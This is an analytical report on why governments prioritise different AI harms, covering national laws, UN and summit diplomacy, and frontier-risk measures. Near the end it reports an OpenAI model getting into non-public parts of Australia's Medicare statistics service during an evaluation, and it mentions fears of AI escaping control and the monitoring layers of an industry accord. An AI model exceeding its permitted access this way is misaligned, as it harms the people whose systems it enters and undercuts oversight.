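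A defender of the exposure explanation could argue that the speed of adoption matters more than its level, and there is some evidence for this. Microsoft lists the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest in relative terms between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. At least six of them passed a general AI law, or a code with a chapter on AI, between December 2024 and December 2025: South Korea, El Salvador, Japan, Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. Few other countries outside Europe did so.

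Growth in AI adoption is unlikely to have prompted these laws, because four of the six came before most of the measured growth, and officials had been drafting the other two for months. More likely, governments with big plans for a digital economy both promote AI and legislate on it. Several of these laws, Japan's in particular, do more to promote the technology than to restrict it.

### High use with different rules

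Singapore, the UAE and Norway are all rich and have some of the highest AI use in the world, so the exposure explanation predicts similar rules in all three.

In October 2024 Singapore's parliament passed a ban on deepfakes of election candidates. The ban applies from the calling of an election until polls close, and it also covers fakes made without AI. In November 2025 parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which sets up a commission to help victims of harassment, intimate-image abuse, deepfakes and other online harms. Singapore has no comparable statute on biased hiring software or loss of control over AI. The government deals with the first mostly through voluntary frameworks and with the second by funding an AI safety institute.

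Parliament acted after Singaporeans came across deepfakes and scams, as the exposure explanation predicts. But that explanation also predicts that pressure would spread to other harms as use grew, and Singapore has no general AI law despite the world's second-highest rate of use. Weak institutions can't be the reason. The government's wish to attract AI companies explains this better, since a ban on candidate deepfakes barely affects those companies.

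The UAE has older and broader laws. Its 2021 cybercrime law punishes people who spread rumors or alter a recording or picture to defame someone, which covers most malicious deepfakes. A data protection law from the same year lets people object to some automated decisions. The 2024 charter on AI covers safety, bias and privacy but has no legal force. Both laws predate ChatGPT, so mass use of chatbots can't have caused them. They fit the interests of a state that wants to control public speech and attract foreign money for data centers.

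Norway is moving towards the strictest rules of the three. In June 2025 its government published a draft law to apply the EU AI Act, which covers risks ranging from biased hiring software to the most capable general-purpose models. The harms Norway prioritizes in AI law are therefore largely those the EU chose. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before chatbots were widely used, so Norwegians' use of them did not shape its main categories.

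The evidence period for the index closed three months after Norway's draft came out, so Norway had the highest score in the world before it passed any such law. Older institutions probably account for much of the score. The data protection authority has run a testing programme for AI projects since 2020. That year it also told the International Baccalaureate that it planned to order corrections to grades set by a formula after the pandemic cancelled exams. The authority took up this automated decision because it already had powers over personal data, which fits the capacity explanation.

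Interests can explain why Norway differs from Singapore, but capacity can't, because both countries could enforce a strict law. Norwegian companies sell into the European single market and gain from having the same rules as their customers, and Norway has no leading AI developer whose costs would rise. Singapore and the UAE, by contrast, compete for companies that could go elsewhere.

### Binding rules without leading use

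Kazakhstan's president signed a law on AI in November 2025. Microsoft estimated AI use there at 13.7% for the second half of that year. The law bans systems that manipulate people without their awareness, exploit the vulnerable or score citizens by their behaviour. It also restricts emotion recognition and live face recognition in public places, and requires labels on synthetic content.

Few Kazakhs could have encountered most of these systems. The labels have a more direct cause, since fraudsters had circulated fake videos of President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev promoting investment schemes. The rest of the list resembles the EU's banned practices so closely that drafters almost certainly worked from them. Capacity explains little, because the ministry responsible for AI was only two months old. Interest explains somewhat more, because Tokayev wants to make the country a digital hub, and a modern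 AI law is an easy way to show investors and foreign governments that he is serious.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. It sorts systems into three levels of risk, bans the use of AI to deceive people with fake people or events or to exploit vulnerable groups, and requires labels on AI-generated media. It also protects national security and public order, and sets up a development fund for Vietnamese AI. AI use was 23.5% in the second half of 2025, high for a country with Vietnam's income. Vietnamese banks had been asking customers for face checks on larger transfers since July 2024 because of fraud.

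The exposure explanation fits Vietnam better than Kazakhstan, but Jordan is evidence against it. Jordan had a slightly higher AI user share than Vietnam in early 2026 (29.7% against 26.5%) and has about the same income per person, but its government has relied on a strategy and a code of ethics for AI. Vietnam's one-party state has a stronger interest in policing online content and more hope of building a domestic AI industry. Those interests predict the difference between the two governments better than AI use does.

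Brazil scores 63.3 on the index, ahead of every country outside Europe, with a user share of 19.1%. Its binding rules come from several institutions. In February 2024, the Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes in election campaigns and required labels on other AI-generated material. Candidates who break the ban can lose the right to run or, if elected, their office. In July 2024, the data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, then lifted the order the next month after Meta agreed to changes. That December, the Senate passed a general AI bill with stricter duties for high-risk systems and sent it to the lower house.

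Institutional capacity explains Brazil well. The electoral court writes its own rules for each election and has judges to enforce them, so it could act without waiting for Congress. Public opinion would also predict action, because Brazilians are among the most worried people in Pew's surveys. The country had also fought over online disinformation for years before chatbots appeared, so Brazilians had plenty of exposure to online harm that didn't come from their own use of AI.

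Kyrgyzstan is the hardest case for all three explanations. Its user share was 7.6% in the first half of 2025, among the lowest in the index's published lists, but its score of 51.64 is the second highest in Asia. In July 2025 its president signed a Digital Code whose AI chapter sets stricter duties for systems that could seriously harm people. The chapter covers risk in general and does not single out deepfakes, fraud or any other harm that ordinary people would recognize. Few Kyrgyz use AI, the state has a small budget for inspectors, and the country has no AI industry to protect or hold back. Most likely, lawyers who were already rewriting the country's digital law included AI because other governments were doing so.

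Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan suggest a fourth explanation, which is that governments borrow laws from other countries. They can do this without AI use, capacity or strong interests at home. Borrowing explains the text of a law better than its enforcement.

### Explanations against cases

The table adds three countries, and earlier comparisons covered their laws and timing. "Good" means the explanation predicts both the harms the government chose and how firmly it acted, and "partial" means it predicts only one.

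| Case | Exposure | Capacity | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Partial: deepfakes and online abuse, but no general law | Poor: could enforce far more | Good: attracts AI companies |
| UAE | Poor: highest use, main laws older than chatbots | Poor: could enforce more | Good: investment and control of speech |
| Norway | Partial: high use, but the EU chose the harms | Good: established privacy regulator | Partial: access to the EU market |
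| Kazakhstan | Partial: deepfake fraud, but few users | Poor: new ministry | Partial: signal to investors |
| Vietnam | Partial: fraud and rising use, but Jordan differs | Partial: strong control of online content | Good: public order and domestic industry |
| Brazil | Partial: worried public, modest use | Good: electoral court and privacy authority | Poor: no clear gain |
| Kyrgyzstan | Poor: very low use | Poor: few resources for enforcement | Poor: no clear gain |
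| South Korea | Partial: visible scandal, before the surge in use | Good: existing offence and trained police | Partial: general law also promotes industry |
| China | Poor: rules came before mass use | Good: existing censors | Good: political control |
| United States (federal) | Partial: intimate deepfakes, but little else | Poor: could regulate more | Good: AI lead and national security |

The interest explanation fits the most cases well, partly because an analyst can nearly always find a fitting interest after the fact. The choice of cases is also biased against the exposure explanation. Most of these countries were chosen because their AI use and their rules don't match, and a random sample would include many, such as Ireland, where they do. The table can show that use is neither necessary nor sufficient for binding rules, but not how much use matters on average.

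### The study that would settle it

Comparisons between countries at one moment will always mix use with income, legal tradition and geography. A better study would follow the same countries for several years and ask whether a government's priorities shift after its people's use of AI does. For each harm, the researchers would estimate an equation such as:

priority(i, t) = β × use(i, t−1) + γ × capacity(i, t−1) + θ × interest(i, t−1) + a(i) + b(t) + error

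Here i is the country and t is the year. The constant a(i) accounts for whatever stays the same about a country, including most of the effect of income, and b(t) accounts for events that reach every country at once, such as the release of a much better model. The exposure explanation predicts a positive β, the capacity explanation a positive γ, and the interest explanation a positive θ.

A two-country example with invented scores shows how β is calculated. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, AI use rose by 11.2 points in South Korea and 3.3 points in Norway. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 3, South Korea's score for emotional dependence on chatbots then rose from 0 to 2 and Norway's from 0 to 1. South Korea's score rose by one unit more than Norway's and its use by 7.9 points more, so β is about 0.13 units per point.

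The priority score should measure each harm separately and give actions more weight than mentions. Human readers should check a good share of the scores, and other researchers should score interests blind. EU members should count as one case for the AI Act and as separate cases for their own actions, such as appointing regulators.

Scoring harms separately also allows a sharper test. People can become emotionally dependent on chatbots only if they use them, but a foreign gang can use a cloned voice to defraud people in a country with hardly any AI users. If adoption itself matters, it should affect policy on chatbot dependence much more than policy on voice fraud. If it affects both about equally, governments are probably reacting to worldwide news. Governments should act earlier on harms that already have a regulator if capacity matters, and on harms whose control mainly costs foreign companies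 money if economic interest matters.

To deal with reverse causation, the researchers could check whether new rules predict later AI use. They could also look for increases in use that no national policy caused. Better language support is a promising source of these. Microsoft reports that accuracy in Japanese on a standard set of exam questions rose from 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80% with GPT-4o, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. American developers made that improvement independently of Japanese law. Microsoft also found that countries where most people speak languages with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, use less AI even after adjusting for income and internet access. A study could therefore compare governments before and after the models became good at their people's languages.

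The weakness of this approach is that a model that writes better Japanese also helps foreign fraudsters write to Japanese pensioners. The approach would show that exposure in the broad sense matters, but not that domestic use does, unless the results differed between chatbot dependence and fraud.

Most of the data needed for this test do not exist yet. Open Data Kosovo's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) reports that the first edition covered 138 countries from November 2021 to November 2023, so two editions now span almost four years. But Microsoft's country figures begin in 2025, near the end of the second edition, which also distinguished more firmly between having a policy and carrying it out. Researchers would need a third edition, or their own scoring of new laws, and they would have to allow for the time parliaments take to pass laws. South Korea's general AI law took more than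 four years from the first bills to the final vote. Even if a study started from the 2025 user figures and gave governments only two years to respond, it could not give a reliable answer before about 2028.

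## What governments ask for in international forums

Researchers can already compare what governments say at international meetings, including governments with hardly any AI rules. These statements are weaker evidence of a government's priorities than its laws are, partly because the speaker may be bargaining for something.

### The UN consultation

The broadest of these meetings is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Companies, researchers and campaign groups also took part. Delegates exchange views but cannot adopt binding rules.

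The organizers invited written submissions before the session and received more than 1,500. ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is the most direct evidence that governments as a group rank AI problems differently from other groups, but the method was crude.

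The reply of CCG Delhi, an Indian research centre, reproduces the questions. Respondents could tick up to four of seven themes, including "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", capacity-building, human rights, and transparency and oversight. They did not have to rank them, so "first" presumably means that more respondents in a group ticked that theme than any other. Many must have ticked both safety and capacity-building, as did CCG Delhi and CCIA (2026), an American trade group for technology companies. ITU announced the order without the counts, so the size of the gap between the two themes is unknown.

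The ITU also gave no breakdown by region, so its single figure for "governments" could hide a split between rich and poor states.

| Governments replying | Ticked capacity-building | Ticked safety |
|---|---|---|
| 70 from developing countries | 60 | 45 |
| 30 from rich countries | 10 | 24 |
| All 100 | 70 | 69 |

In international forums, governments as a whole put capacity-building first, although rich ones strongly prefer safety. The overall ranking may reflect the number of developing countries, since more than two-thirds of the UN's 193 members belong to the Group of 77, the main bloc of such countries.

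Geography is a less likely explanation for the contrast between governments and everyone else. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. If African and Asian campaigners put safety first while their governments put capacity-building first, the difference has more to do with the respondents' jobs than with how many people in their countries use AI, since communications ministries have to find money for data centers and rights groups work with people AI has harmed.

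The form's labels are vague. CCG Delhi ticked safety but asked the UN to look beyond frontier risks, such as nuclear and biological threats, to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. The form had no separate option for frontier risks, so the result can't show that any group puts them first. Capacity-building can also include safety work. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries in Geneva, used its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) to ask for help building institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems". A government that wanted its own model testers could reasonably have ticked only capacity-building.

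### What ministers said in Geneva

The speeches partly substitute for the missing breakdown. On July 7, 27 people spoke in the session for governments. *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* contains a transcript of the session made by the United Nations' speech-recognition software. The table lists seven of the speeches beside Microsoft's AI user shares for the first quarter of 2026.

| Country | AI user share | Main request or offer | Dangers mentioned |
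|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 63.4% | Common standards for data and for testing AI | Risks that nobody yet understands |
| Ireland | 48.4% | Shared terms for transparency and oversight | Effects on fundamental rights |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | Shared evidence, aid for AI in Africa and Asia | None specific |
| United States | 31.3% | Wider adoption, export of American AI | Harm to children, censorship |
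| Côte d'Ivoire | 13.1% | Shared benefits, rules across borders | Ideological influence |
| Thailand | 12.4% | A place for other countries to test AI rules | Fragmented rules, lost trust |
| Rwanda | 7.2% | Infrastructure, skills, money, common African rules | Unequal gains |

Governments' requests are loosely related to how much their countries use AI. Governments in high-use countries mostly spoke about standards or offered help, while those in low-use countries more often asked for help. Differences in national income would produce the same pattern. The dangers governments raised were not related to AI use in the same way, because few speakers at any level of use named a specific harm.

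Eleven of the 27 speakers came from African countries, and most of them asked for money, computing power or skills. Uganda's minister said that Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Malawi's minister said that poor countries must meet the same high standards as rich ones without the means to do so, and must either take unacceptable risks or fall behind.

Some low-adoption governments were more specific about harm than the rich ones. Namibia's minister warned that AI is increasing digital violence against women. Mali's minister spoke of biased systems and foreign control of data, and Pakistan's spoke of lost jobs and new dependencies. Under the exposure explanation, these governments would say little about near-term harms.

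The Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in a joint statement with China. It asked for permanent support for capacity-building, voluntary funding, a Dialogue that arranges practical help, and better coordination within the UN. It accepted principles such as human oversight and safeguards against bias, but said they must come with "concrete support". Singapore and the UAE, the two countries with the highest AI use, belong to the group, so low use can't be the only reason for endorsing the statement. However, a bloc this large has to choose wording that all its members can accept.

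The EU devoted more of its speech to risk than most speakers did. The written version, the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), covers the manipulation of children, attacks on power grids, energy use, financial instability and the replacement of journalists and artists. It also calls for countries to quickly share information about frontier AI. In May, EU diplomats argued that trust in AI should not rest only on companies' self-assessment and voluntary disclosure, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*. But in Geneva the American representative, Katie Strickland, said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work.

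No government speaker that day mentioned biological weapons. The EU's remark about power grids came closest to a frontier risk. Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, and Bahrain is exploring a study for a global treaty on AI risks. The British minister described support for AI tools in more than 40 African languages and for a maternal health service in Kenya. She didn't mention frontier AI, although her government hosted the first summit on its dangers and runs one of the leading institutes that test for them.

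### The co-chairs' summary

El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN chaired the session and afterwards identified four areas of emerging agreement, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
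- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four mentions large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or loss of control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did raise frontier risks when he opened the meeting, asking for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to check their risks, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. A list of agreements leaves out whatever governments dispute or ignore, and the speeches suggest that most governments had not taken a position on frontier risks.

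Five civil society coalitions wanted the summary to go further and asked the co-chairs to list uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and systems that make chemical, biological or nuclear threats much worse (Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026)). Aneja and Gupta criticize the Dialogue for assuming that more access to AI is always desirable. They also note that participants hardly discussed AI in war or in domestic surveillance. Many governments have an interest in avoiding both subjects.

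### From Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of summits focused on frontier risks at first and later moved away from them. The signatory counts below come mostly from *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, by Research ICT Africa, a policy institute in Cape Town.

| Summit | Main emphasis | Who signed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 29 governments, including the United States, China and the EU | None of the main participants |
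| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement), 10 countries and the EU (safety science) | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Innovation, jobs and public-interest AI | 61 countries, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, development and sovereignty | 88 signatories, including the United States and China | Few of the main participants |

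In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed it, although few of their citizens used AI and their own AI strategies focus mostly on development. At the same summit, ten countries backed a statement on safety testing, and Britain announced its AI Safety Institute.

In Seoul, ten rich countries and the EU agreed to link AI safety institutes in an international network. Ministers from a larger group, which again included Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks.

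The American and British governments refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't do enough to address harder questions of national security. The signatories promised to narrow digital divides, and backers put $400 million into Current AI, a project to develop AI in the public interest.

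In New Delhi, India's government organized the agenda around people, planet and progress. It announced voluntary projects, including a charter on affordable access to AI, a collection of AI uses that other countries could copy, and a shared store of tools for testing whether AI is trustworthy. Research ICT Africa welcomed the broader participation but called the commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It says that 75% of the signatories were from the Global South and 35% from the North, which adds up to 110%. If the figure for the North is right, the South's share was 65%.

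The United States signed the New Delhi text even though its chief delegate, Michael Kratsios, said on the summit's last scheduled day that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration is not binding and creates no authority over companies. Kratsios objected that bureaucracies and central control would hold back adoption. The American government had also opposed the UN's plans in the Security Council in September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*).

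Between 2023 and 2026, access and investment rose up the international agenda, while near-term harms such as fraud and deepfakes did not, even though hundreds of millions of people began using AI. The hosts' interests explain this change better than public exposure to harm does. Britain wanted to lead on safety testing, France had an AI industry to promote, and India wanted to speak for the Global South. Guest governments largely accepted the host's agenda. Rwanda, for example, signed a warning about catastrophe in 2023 and asked for infrastructure in 2026, and nothing suggests that its priorities at home had reversed.

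The increase from 29 signatories at the British summit to 88 in New Delhi is poor evidence of growing agreement. The British government invited a small group of countries, while more than 100 took part in New Delhi. Governments also find it easier to sign a text that promises voluntary cooperation on development than one that could lead to limits on the most capable models.

### Rival coalitions

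In summer 2026, China and the United States each invited other countries to join its own AI group. At a Shanghai conference in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials say it is meant to help countries build their own AI and close the "intelligence gap". China's planning agency also published an action plan at the conference, covering computing power, open technology, security and other areas.

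Experts at a Brookings Institution meeting, which Tanner and colleagues summarize, doubted that the organization offers much yet. No Western countries and few African ones had joined, and some of the experts thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had done more for poorer countries by releasing AI models that anyone can download. A university in Lusaka, for example, can use those models even if its government hasn't joined any organization.

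The US State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including the EU, Argentina, Kazakhstan and Panama, joined at a second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring growth in AI.

Pax Silica has the most to offer countries with something the chip industry needs, such as minerals, factories or ports. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a system that speeds shipments of chips and minerals through customs, starting in Panama. Even at the maximum, the projects would total $150 million, about an eighth of what Kenya's AI strategy requires. Signatories hope for something more valuable, an assurance that they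 will keep their access to the best American models. They became anxious about losing that access after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Such an assurance matters less to a country where most people lack a computer or a reliable internet connection.

Neither coalition is mainly about preventing harm. A low-adoption government that joins one can hope for models, investment or equipment, but it gets little help with voice-cloning fraud. Membership also doesn't simply follow AI use. Singapore and the UAE have signed the Pax Silica declaration and belong to the Group of 77, which issues its UN statements jointly with China.

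The UN is a third source of help, open to everyone but short of money. More than 20 countries, including China, Germany, Kenya and Rwanda, have nominated centres for a network to share AI skills. Guterres also wants a Global Fund for AI, which would rely on voluntary contributions. UN agencies already run hundreds of AI capacity-building projects. A UNESCO official told the Geneva meeting that these have produced 508 tools and 498 research products but only 152 training or reporting outputs. This help may therefore not match what ministers say they lack.

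### Priorities or bargaining positions?

Comparing a government's speeches with its laws and spending shows whether it asks abroad for what it wants at home. Several governments take the same position in both. American officials resist mandatory rules for AI developers at home and abroad. Most African governments put development first both in their strategies and in Geneva, and Kenya's plans to spend heavily on AI suggest that the preference is sincere.

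Other governments emphasize different things abroad than at home. In Geneva, Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". In the same speech, she praised a 2025 regulation that keeps children under 16 off high-risk platforms and said that platforms had deactivated 5 million accounts in five months. Her government is willing to impose strict rules on foreign companies, but wants help before it accepts obligations written by others. China's regulators put political order first at home, while its ambassador in Geneva spoke on "bridging AI divides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026)). EU officials offered their risk-based rules as experience others could learn from in the same summer that the EU postponed the strictest of them.

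These gaps can arise even when a government is sincere. Governments use international meetings to ask for what they can't get alone. India was able to require labels on deepfakes on its own, but it can't close the gap in computing power by passing a law. So a minister with five minutes to speak will ask for computing power and leave out deepfakes, even if voters at home care more about them. Governments also lose nothing by requesting capacity-building and might gain money, so they have a reason to put it first whatever their other priorities. The consultation result is therefore good evidence that governments want help, but weak evidence that they rank near-term harms low.

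The same reasoning makes governments' silence on frontier risks stronger evidence of their priorities. Domestic laws can't protect a country from a dangerous model built elsewhere, so a government that worried about such models would have good reason to raise them at the UN, but most did not. This may be partly because most governments sent ministers for communications or digital affairs, whose job is to connect villages to the internet and attract investment. Officials who work on weapons or intelligence would probably have raised different dangers, and they tend to discuss those dangers with allies in private.

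## Prospects for agreement on frontier-risk measures

Governments that worry about frontier risks mostly discuss four kinds of measure. Developers could test models for dangerous abilities before release and report serious incidents to a government. Governments could set a capability threshold above which a model needs extra care, or agree to prohibit certain uses of AI. One government could adopt some of these measures alone, but others need the consent of nearly all governments.

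| Measure | Whose consent it needs | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer, or a government that can bar it from a market | A legal duty in the EU, a voluntary system in the United States |
| Incident reporting | One regulator for reports at home, both governments for warnings across borders | Laws in force in the EU and California, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and a planned US-Chinese alert channel |
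| Capability thresholds | Each regulator for its own line, all of them for a common one | Different numbers in the EU and South Korea, a secret test in the United States |
| Agreed prohibitions | Every state that could do the forbidden thing | No general ban, but a US-Chinese understanding on military decisions |

### Testing before release

The EU has regulated frontier AI without needing other countries' consent. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover from August 2026. American and Chinese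 companies must comply for models they offer in Europe, but not for models they never offer there, even if those models are dangerous while still in the laboratory.

The American system is voluntary and covers fewer dangers. Trump set it up in his June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The National Security Agency runs secret tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and its director decides which are "covered frontier models", so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was bad at hacking would not qualify. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

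Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't mention testing and gives identifying covered models as the only purpose of the 30 days. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, has separate agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it is unclear whether these are connected to the order. The framework is now final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But it was still confidential in September, when a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Other governments would need to see the framework's threshold before they could adopt it.

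On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The monitoring should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems in ways nobody intended.

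The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes a vague reference to later laws or regulations. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Auditors who examine models during training could catch problems that release rules would miss. However, the companies hire the auditors themselves, and no Chinese or European developer signed the accord.

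### Where to draw the line

With a common compute threshold, every government would know which models to worry about. South Korea's rules and a Chinese standards framework both use a reference point near 10²⁶ operations, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website. The essay recommends an international threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, combined with evidence that a model is much more capable than earlier ones.

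Few organizations can train a model that large. If a modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A developer can report its operation count without revealing anything else about the model, and a government can roughly check it against the chips and electricity the developer used.

A fixed computation threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, matching a model at today's 10²⁶ line would take only 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in two years, which is below the South Korean line and barely above the EU's. A year later it would take 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both. The American approach of testing abilities directly avoids this problem, but it requires expert testers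 and access to the model, and most governments have neither.

### Incidents and bans

The EU and California already make developers report serious incidents, and New York will do the same when its RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days in most cases, and New York will allow about 72 hours. California and New York have coordinated on what counts as an incident, according to Tanner and colleagues. A common definition matters more than a common deadline, because if definitions differ, a developer could have to report the theft of a model in Paris but not in Seoul.

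Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. The two governments would also share testing methods through a dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

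By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what the recipient of a warning should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who worries that a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, if an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, a call from Washington would help only if officials in Beijing had reason to believe it.

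Prohibitions are the hardest measure to agree on, since one state that refuses can undo much of the benefit. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Governments have come closest on military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is far weaker than a ban on autonomous weapons, because a general can approve an operation in which drones pick their own targets. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on AI safety at the same meeting, but there is little evidence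 of what the guardrails are.

Older treaties address some frontier risks. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons whether or not AI helped to design them. But it has no inspectors, and it binds governments, whereas the main fear about AI is that it will help terrorists.

### Are a few developer states enough?

A handful of governments could do most of what is needed before a model's release. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN scientific panel figures reported by Tanner and colleagues. If those two governments made their companies test every model above a threshold, the tests would cover nearly all of the most capable models, even if countries such as Kenya or Norway disagreed. A small group can also negotiate faster and keep secrets better. Tests for help with biological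 weapons produce information that nobody wants to share with 193 governments, and in a forum that works by consensus a single state can block agreement, as Russia did on autonomous weapons.

On this view, differences in harm priorities between high-adoption and low-adoption countries hardly matter for frontier risks, because the United States and China would handle those risks. Rwanda could still ask for infrastructure and Ireland for transparency.

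The argument is much weaker for models that anyone can download. Users can remove these models' safeguards more easily, and developers cannot recall the models after release, according to a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report on Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. If someone in Lagos or Manila misuses a copy, only the Nigerian or Philippine authorities can easily find and arrest that person. The developer states could prevent this by stopping such releases, but China would lose some of the goodwill and influence it has gained in poorer countries by offering free models.

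Data centres give user states another kind of leverage. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A government can inspect a data centre on its territory and demand the customer list. American officials can threaten to cut off the supply of chips, but they can't easily see how customers use chips already installed.

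User states can also be harmed, including by AI developers. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia had no say over the exercise, and under an agreement limited to the United States and China, it might never have learned what happened. Criminals also route attacks through servers in countries with few investigators, so police there need the skill and willingness to preserve evidence.

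Legitimacy matters too, though its effect is harder to measure. A government that had no part in writing a rule can sign it and then ignore it, as Indonesia politely warned with the phrase "capacity before compliance". But resentment at being left out has practical consequences only where the cooperation of user states matters. The case for including them is therefore strong for rules on downloadable models, data centres and policing, and weak for rules on testing a model that an American company keeps on its own servers.

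### Are the major powers converging?

GCSP's essay argues that governments that disagree about almost everything else now share four fears: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems, AI assistance with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that escape control. It cites frontier-risk frameworks from China and the UAE, laws in South Korea and California, and a 269-page bipartisan draft in the US Congress. The essay is an advocate's account, since it previews a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank that wants a global compact on these risks.

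Part of the claim has independent support. Officials and experts at the Brookings meeting summarized by Tanner and colleagues also saw agreement on the risks, and noted that China's AI law uses the International AI Safety Report's division into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.

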